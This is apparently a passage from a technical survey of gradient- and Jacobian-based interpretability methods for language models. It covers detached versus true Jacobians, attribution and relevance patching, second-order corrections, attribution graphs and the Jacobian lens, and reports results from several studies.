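The researchers compared these marginal attention scores with the Frobenius norms of the true Jacobian's blocks, which they estimated with random vectors. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, over 85 documents, the average rank correlation was 0.635 after they removed the effect of a token's position. Using the attention weights alone lowered it to 0.534, and comparing scores from different documents gave 0.022. Marginal attention therefore carries information about the true Jacobian for a given text, but it often ranks tokens differently.

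Some of this agreement may come from the text rather than the mechanism. Jacobian norms for four Mamba models, which have no attention, had correlations of 0.42 to 0.47 with the average attention scores of the transformer models, almost as high as the 0.50 for Qwen2.5-0.5B on the same documents. Some words may matter more to any good predictor, in which case attention scores and Jacobian norms would both tend to be higher for those words.

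A comparison of 16 models used the gradient of the log-probability of the actual next token because computing the block norms would have taken too much compute. The correlation between each model's scores and the consensus of the other models averaged 0.772 for gradient scores and 0.861 for unweighted attention scores. Both figures measure agreement between models and don't measure how closely attention matches the Jacobian.

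The paper's measurements are more relevant to whether similar outputs imply similar derivatives. Among 26 pairs of models that split text into the same tokens, pairs with a larger gap between their output scores tended to have less similar gradients, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The paper proves a related result for sufficiently smooth models, but its measurements don't establish the limit on curvature that the theorem requires.

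Another simplification is the assumption that attention heads' contributions don't cancel. In four trained models, the combined norm of these contributions was 3% to 17% lower than it would be if they were perpendicular. They were typically close to perpendicular throughout the layers, so cancellation within a layer is probably not the main source of error. These results don't show how well marginal attention matches the Jacobian at each depth.

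### Whole Jacobians

Golden compares detached and true Jacobians only by how well they reconstruct the network's output, and Fernando and Guitchounts compute only true Jacobians, so neither paper reports the relative Frobenius error of a detached Jacobian.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the measured ratio ‖J − I‖_F / ‖J‖_F for a single layer falls from 0.96 to 0.52 with depth. This ratio is the relative error of approximating the layer's Jacobian J with the identity matrix, which ignores what the layer computes, so it provides a baseline for evaluating detached Jacobians. A detached Jacobian with a 50% error would be a considerable improvement over the identity in some early layers and almost none in some late ones.

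The true Jacobians also have a low rank once multiplied together. Fernando and Guitchounts measure this by the effective rank,

exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²

and σᵢ are the singular values. For the product over all the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, it was 6.7 out of a possible 4,096. It was 5.9 for Gemma 4 E4B and about 42 for OLMo 3 7B, whose untrained version had 326.

Golden's stable rank equals 1 divided by the largest pᵢ and never exceeds the effective rank, so the stable rank of the Llama product is at most 6.7. This makes it less likely that detaching caused the low ranks Golden found, but the two studies used different models and texts. A proper test would compute both matrices for the same prompts.

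In a different arrangement, freezing attention can lower the rank. *Patch Attention Wisely* (2026) gives a simplified example in which each of N tokens has two numbers. The first is its value, and the second, divided by N, is its attention weight. The output is the average of their products. For the tokens (1, 2) and (3, −1), the gradients, with one row per token, are

| Token | Frozen attention | True gradient |
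|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) |
| (3, −1) | (−0.5, 0) | (−0.5, 1.5) |

The first matrix has rank one and the second has rank two. With attention frozen, the gradient for the second number of either token is zero, although changing that number changes the output. These ranks aren't directly comparable to Golden's, because the matrices here contain the gradient of one output across tokens, whereas Golden's cover many outputs for one token.

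It is less clear how much of the derivative runs through the attention weights in practice. *Chaos in reason* reports the entropy of the attention weights in one language model as a fraction of its maximum. This fraction is 0 if one token gets all the weight and 1 if the weight is spread evenly. It fluctuated between 0.4 and 0.8 across heads and layers, so the softmax was generally not saturated and its derivative didn't vanish. Like Emadi's θ, the entropy doesn't measure the size of the omitted term.

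Averaging Jacobians over many texts, as J-Lens does, introduces another error even if every individual Jacobian is exact. If an output rises with an input in one text and falls equally fast in another, their average derivative is zero, which is wrong for both. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, plotted the singular values of individual and averaged Jacobians for four open language models and found that the averages can differ greatly from the individual matrices.

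They also show which directions survive the averaging. For an input direction v of length 1, the averaged Jacobian J̄ satisfies

‖J̄v‖ = a · ρ_τ · ρ_c.

Here a is the average size of the response, and ρ_τ and ρ_c measure, from 0 to 1, how consistent the response is across later token positions and across contexts. If ρ_τ is 1, a direction with an average response of 10 and a ρ_c of 0.1 contributes 1 to the average, while a direction with a perfectly consistent response of 2 contributes 2. An averaged Jacobian can therefore rank the first direction below the second, even though the first has five times the effect in a typical text.

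## Predicting the effects of interventions

The Jacobian describes the effects of very small changes, but interpretability researchers often make large ones. They set a feature to zero, replace an activation with one from another prompt, or move it far in some direction. For changes of this size, a modified gradient can predict the effects better than the true derivative.

### Small steps and large ones

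At t = −2, SiLU (Swish) has a true slope of −0.091 and a detached slope of 0.119. The table compares the changes that the two slopes predict when t moves from −2 to a new value.

| New value of t | Actual change in output | Predicted with the true slope | Predicted with the detached slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.9 | −0.009 | −0.009 | 0.012 |
| −1 | −0.031 | −0.091 | 0.119 |
| −0.5 | 0.050 | −0.136 | 0.179 |
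| 0 | 0.238 | −0.182 | 0.238 |
| 2 | 2.000 | −0.363 | 0.477 |

The true slope correctly predicts the effect of the smallest step but gives the wrong sign for the step to zero, which the detached slope predicts exactly. The detached slope gives the wrong sign for the smallest step and starts to give the better prediction at about t = −0.63.

The change over a whole step equals the step times the average slope along the way. For a network, this is

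f(x + δ) − f(x) = (average of J between x and x + δ) · δ.

The true Jacobian at x gives only the slope at the start of the path from the original value to its replacement. Since SiLU(0) = 0, the detached slope SiLU(t)/t is the average slope between t and zero, so it exactly predicts the effect of setting t to zero. It is generally not exact for other replacements. For example, the average slope from −2 to 2 is 0.5, which is far from both the detached slope and the true slope at −2.

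Detaching can also help with normalization. Suppose that RMSNorm, without learned scales or ε, receives (1, 7) and a researcher replaces this input with (7, 1). Both vectors have a root-mean-square of 5, so the output changes by (1.2, −1.2). The detached Jacobian predicts this change exactly because it holds constant the root-mean-square, which is the same for both inputs. The true Jacobian predicts a change of (1.34, −0.19).

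If the researcher instead sets the 7 to zero, the root-mean-square falls to 0.71 and the first output rises from 0.2 to 1.41. The detached Jacobian predicts no change in that output. Freezing the scale therefore predicts the effect of a replacement well when the vector's length stays about the same, but badly when the vector shrinks a lot.

### Attribution patching

In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as which of two names comes first. The researcher then repeats one run, replacing a single component's activation a with its value from the other run, a + δ. The effect is the resulting change in some score M, often the difference between two logits. Each component requires another run, so testing every component of a large model is slow.

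Attribution patching estimates the effect from the gradient:

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · δ.

One backward pass provides ∇M for every component, so the whole method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared these estimates with the real effects of patching connections between components in a small model that completes Python documentation. The fit was weak, with an R² of 0.27 (a correlation of about 0.52). The best-fit line had a slope of 0.53, so the estimates were roughly twice as large as the real effects.

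To see why, they moved one connection's activation gradually from its original value to the replacement. The score rose quickly at first and then leveled off, so a straight line with the initial slope overestimated the change. They found the same pattern in the other outliers they examined.

Even so, the method was useful for finding circuits, the sets of components responsible for a particular behavior. On two of three tasks, it was better than ACDC, a much slower algorithm based on activation patching, at recovering circuits that researchers had already identified. The estimates can therefore be useful for ranking components even when they get the sizes of the effects wrong. Syed and colleagues caution that the human-identified circuits are imperfect.

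Attribution patching can fail even when the derivative is correct. Suppose M is the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the original ones. Before patching, M is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero, and attribution patching predicts that patching any component will have no effect.

### Curvature in later layers

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced the error of attribution patching to curvature. For a smooth score,

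M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation moves. Attribution patching keeps only the first term.

Most of the curvature relevant to the error arises in later layers, as the change passes through them, rather than in the patched neuron's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the activation function's curvature and almost uncorrelated with it (0.04). Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%.

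They therefore computed the second-order term for the whole network. Differentiating ∇M · δ gives the product Hδ with one more backward pass, without building H. For large changes, they split δ into several steps and recomputed the gradient and the correction at each step.

The table shows results for two tasks, indirect object identification (IOI) and factual recall. In IOI, the model has to complete a sentence such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to" with the right name. The error is the average over the five attention heads or other components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects.

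| Model and task | Attribution patching | With second-order correction | With the correction in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia 410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

On indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 and Llama, the five-step correction removed more than 80% of the error. It helped little with factual recall, where the prompts differed by a random token. In Pythia 410M, the replacement was so large that a single correction overshot and made the estimate worse.

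Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points along the path, was about as accurate as the five-step correction on most of the smaller models' tasks. Zhang and Wang estimate that applying it to each head separately would take about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more. Both methods need additional gradients for each component, whereas attribution patching estimates the effects of all components from a single backward pass.

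### Relevance patching

Relevance patching keeps the low cost by using a modified gradient instead. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues replace ∇M in the formula with a vector ρ from their backward rules:

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ρ · δ.

They compared both methods against activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts with the two names swapped. The score was the difference between the two names' logits. They used the backward rules described earlier, but without detaching the attention weights. The half rule applied only to Qwen2 and Gemma 2, the models with gated layers.

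The table gives the correlation with the real patching effects for attribution patching (AtP) and relevance patching (RelP).

| Model | Residual stream, AtP | Residual stream, RelP | Attention outputs, AtP | Attention outputs, RelP | Feedforward outputs, AtP | Feedforward outputs, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
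| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Relevance patching did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons, with the largest gains for feedforward outputs. The GPT-2 and Pythia models have no gated layers, so their improvement comes entirely from detaching normalization scales and activation factors. This fits the normalization example above, since swapping two names probably changes the direction of the residual stream much more than its length, in which case a frozen scale is a good approximation.

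The results are less convincing for Qwen2 7B, the largest model. Its correlation of 0.55 for the residual stream means a straight-line fit explains only about 30% of the variation in the real effects. Correlation also ignores scale, so estimates that were all double the real effects would still have a correlation of 1. All these figures come from one task with very similar sentences.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used relevance patching to find circuits for subject–verb agreement in Pythia 70M. The circuits consisted of features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split the model's activations into more interpretable parts. These circuits reproduced about as much of the model's performance as circuits found with ten steps of integrated gradients, and finding them took less computation.

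The later paper *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) casts doubt on how interchangeable these methods are. It applied relevance patching and a version of integrated gradients to five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks with 1,000 examples each. For each example, Li and Subramani selected the 10% of attention heads and feedforward blocks with the highest scores. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of its examples.

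Each method found fairly consistent circuits across examples. The task circuit covered a median of 78% of an individual example's circuit with relevance patching and 89% with integrated gradients. But the two methods' scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36.

Their circuits for the same task also had little in common, with an overlap of 0.23 (the number of shared components divided by the number in either circuit). The integrated-gradients circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

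Both methods estimate the effect of replacing an activation, so they can't both be accurate when they disagree this much. Li and Subramani did not compare the scores with activation patching, so their results don't show which method is closer to the real effects. Consistency across examples doesn't show which is more accurate either, because a method with a strong bias toward certain components would select them every time.

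They also tested the circuits by setting the selected components to zero. With integrated gradients, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. The difference was 5.4 points with relevance patching. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks, but relevance patching found few of the same neurons from one example to the next, and the task circuit covered a median of only 4.5% of an example's circuit.

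### Changing one thing or several

The best gradient also depends on what else changes at the same time. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attention score that multiplies a query 4X by a key 5X. At X = 3, the query is 12, the key is 15 and the score is 180. Setting X to zero lowers the score by 180, but the gradient is 120, which predicts a drop of 3 × 120 = 360. Halving the gradient gives the correct answer.

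If an intervention sets only the query to zero, the score again falls by 180. The ordinary gradient through the query predicts this exactly, but the half rule predicts a fall of only 90. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that halving is too coarse when a component affects the query and key unequally.

The second-order correction, ½ δᵀHδ, handles both cases. For the change in X, it adds 180 to the first-order estimate of −360, giving −180. For the query alone, the second derivative is zero, so the correction leaves the accurate first-order estimate unchanged. Unlike the half rule, which applies the same factor to every intervention, the correction depends on the change δ.

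Attention weights raise a similar problem. Suppose two tokens each have a weight of 0.495 and a value of 1, and a third has a weight of 0.01 and a value of 0. The output is 0.99. Lowering the attention score of one of the first two tokens by 5 shifts most of its lost weight to the other, which has the same value, so the output falls by only 0.01. Lowering both tokens' scores by 5 reduces the output by 0.59.

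The true derivative predicts a drop of about 0.05 for the joint change, because it assumes the third token's weight stays tiny. Frozen attention predicts no drop. Edin and colleagues call this compensation attention self-repair and found it in every input they tested, in models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

The Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) method recomputes the softmax in the backward pass at a temperature of 2. This spreads the weights more evenly, so the gradient responds to tokens that would matter if the leading scores all fell together. GIM also freezes normalization scales and halves the gradient at products.

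On a benchmark for finding circuits in four language models, GIM scored 2.13 on average, compared with 1.56 for integrated gradients and 0.93 for ordinary attribution patching (higher is better). GIM and integrated gradients performed about equally on another of the benchmark's measures, which ignores whether a component helps or hurts.

Zhang and Wang got nearly the opposite result when they tested components one at a time. GIM's estimates were significantly worse than the ordinary gradient's on 12 of 13 model-task combinations. For IOI in GPT-2, GIM's error was 54.7%, compared with 18.1% for attribution patching.

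The two findings are compatible because the benchmark tests circuits by changing many connections at once, while Zhang and Wang replaced single activations. Edin and colleagues designed the softmax rule for joint changes and say the right choice depends on the causal question. They also admit that GIM assumes an intervention affects all the interacting attention scores, which won't always be true.

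### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use a detached Jacobian to map how a model's internal features affect each other. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that reproduces the outputs of the model's feedforward layers from a small number of active features. To analyze a prompt, they detach the attention weights, the normalization scales and the original feedforward outputs. The transcoder's features carry the information that would otherwise pass through the feedforward layers.

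The direct effect of feature s on feature t is then

A = a_s · w,

where a_s is the activation of s, and w is the derivative of t's input with respect to a_s when the nonlinear parts are detached. The effects from all sources, including terms that correct for the transcoder's errors, add up to t's input. With these corrections, the simplified model also reproduces the original model's output exactly on that prompt.

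Ameisen and colleagues stress that matching outputs doesn't guarantee matching mechanisms, so they test the graphs by changing features in the original model. One graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 has separate paths for the last digit of the answer and for its approximate size.

Setting the features for the final 6 to the negative of their normal values, which is a large change, made the model answer 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. The same reasoning suggests that reversing the features for the 9 would give 92, but the model answered 91.

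Across many pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect on the later feature of removing the earlier one. When the same changes were made in the simplified model and the original, their responses one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized mean squared error of about 0.4.

If the squared error is divided by the squared size of the real response, a cosine of 0.8 between the predicted and real responses implies an error of at least 0.36, so most of the error at that point comes from predicting the wrong direction. The errors grow over more layers, and the predicted size of the response can become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization scales cause this, since normalization in the original model would rescale a residual stream that had grown or shrunk.

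These experiments are much less informative about frozen attention. When Ameisen and colleagues change a feature in the original model, they also hold the attention weights at their original values. Both the graph and the test therefore leave out the feature's effect on those weights, so good agreement between them doesn't show that this effect is small.

One of their examples suggests that changes in attention can matter. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", their 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on this answer. They suggest that the word acts mainly by changing where the model attends, which the graph can't show.

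### Averaged Jacobians

Some methods use true Jacobians for large changes but adjust or average them first. Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, approximate how a model gets from a subject, such as a country, to a related answer, such as its capital. If s is the model's internal vector for the subject and o is the vector from which it predicts the answer, their approximation is

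o ≈ βWs + b,

where W is the true Jacobian averaged over several examples and b is a constant vector. With β = 1, the formula underestimated how much o varies between subjects, so they multiplied W by a constant greater than 1.

Normalization can cause this kind of underestimate. Replacing (1, 7) with (7, 1) in the earlier example changes the output by a vector of length 1.70, but the true derivative predicts a length of 1.36. Multiplying the predicted change by 1.25 would correct its length but not its direction.

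The Jacobian lens (J-Lens) averages over far more texts. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, define one matrix for each layer ℓ:

J̄_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the final residual stream at the same token or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of tokens in 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. Most of the experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped one layer before the end, because the last layer sometimes added noise.

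To interpret an activation h, the method multiplies it by J̄_ℓ, then applies the model's final normalization and conversion to token scores. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. The older logit lens does the same with the identity matrix in place of J̄_ℓ.

Each token also has a lens vector, J̄_ℓᵀ times the vector the model uses to score that token. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that this is exactly the direction in which a small step raises the token's average score fastest, because the average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average. A different direction may work better in an individual text, and the result doesn't extend to large steps.

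Gurnee and colleagues nevertheless tested the lens vectors with large changes to the activations. They used questions that require an unstated intermediate answer, removed the activation's component along that answer's lens vector, and measured the change in the model's output probabilities. The change was about twice as large as with vectors from the logit lens or the tuned lens, which trains a separate map for each layer. Swapping one intermediate answer for another also changed the final answer more often than with the other two lenses' vectors.

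### The lens with frozen attention

Gurnee and colleagues also computed the Jacobians without derivatives through the queries and keys, which freezes the attention weights. The lens detected intermediate concepts about as well as before, and removing the resulting vectors sometimes changed the output more than removing those from the full Jacobians.

This doesn't show that the true and frozen Jacobians agree on individual prompts, because the differences can cancel in the average. Suppose a true derivative is 1.8 on one prompt and 0.2 on another, while the frozen derivative is 1 on both. Both average 1, but the frozen derivative is 44% too small on the first prompt and five times the true value on the second.

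The averaged matrices could differ as well. The lens normalizes its result and ranks the tokens, so multiplying the matrix by 2 would leave the ranking unchanged, apart from a small constant's effect in the normalization. Small differences in direction could also leave the same tokens at the top. This variant keeps the true derivatives of the feedforward layers and normalization, so it provides no evidence about detaching those parts.

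The removal test measures how much the output changes, not whether the matrix correctly predicts the change, so a larger causal effect doesn't show that the derivative is more accurate. Golden's steering examples have the same limitation. The larger effect may arise because the derivatives through the attention weights vary greatly between texts and add noise to the average. Comparing the two Jacobians on each prompt before averaging would test this.

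### A failed replication on GPT-2

An independent test of the lens on GPT-2 Small and Medium had much worse results. For each of 60 prompts, the test ranked all tokens by their lens scores and recorded the rank of the model's own top next-token prediction. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. Computing the Jacobians for GPT-2 Small from 150 texts instead of 30 made almost no difference.

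These results conflict less than they seem to. Gurnee and colleagues also found that their lens matched the model's next-token predictions worst of the three, and they don't regard matching them as its purpose. They compared the lenses mainly on unstated intermediate concepts and on interventions, and the GPT-2 test covered neither.

At the one GPT-2 Small layer tested for this, the lens also did worse than the logit lens at predicting each of the next five tokens. This result is harder to reconcile with the lens's purpose, because its Jacobians include effects on later positions. GPT-2 may be unusually well suited to the logit lens, or too small for the Jacobian-based lens to work well. Incorrect derivatives are an unlikely cause, since a check against finite differences in 64-bit arithmetic found relative errors all below one part in a million.
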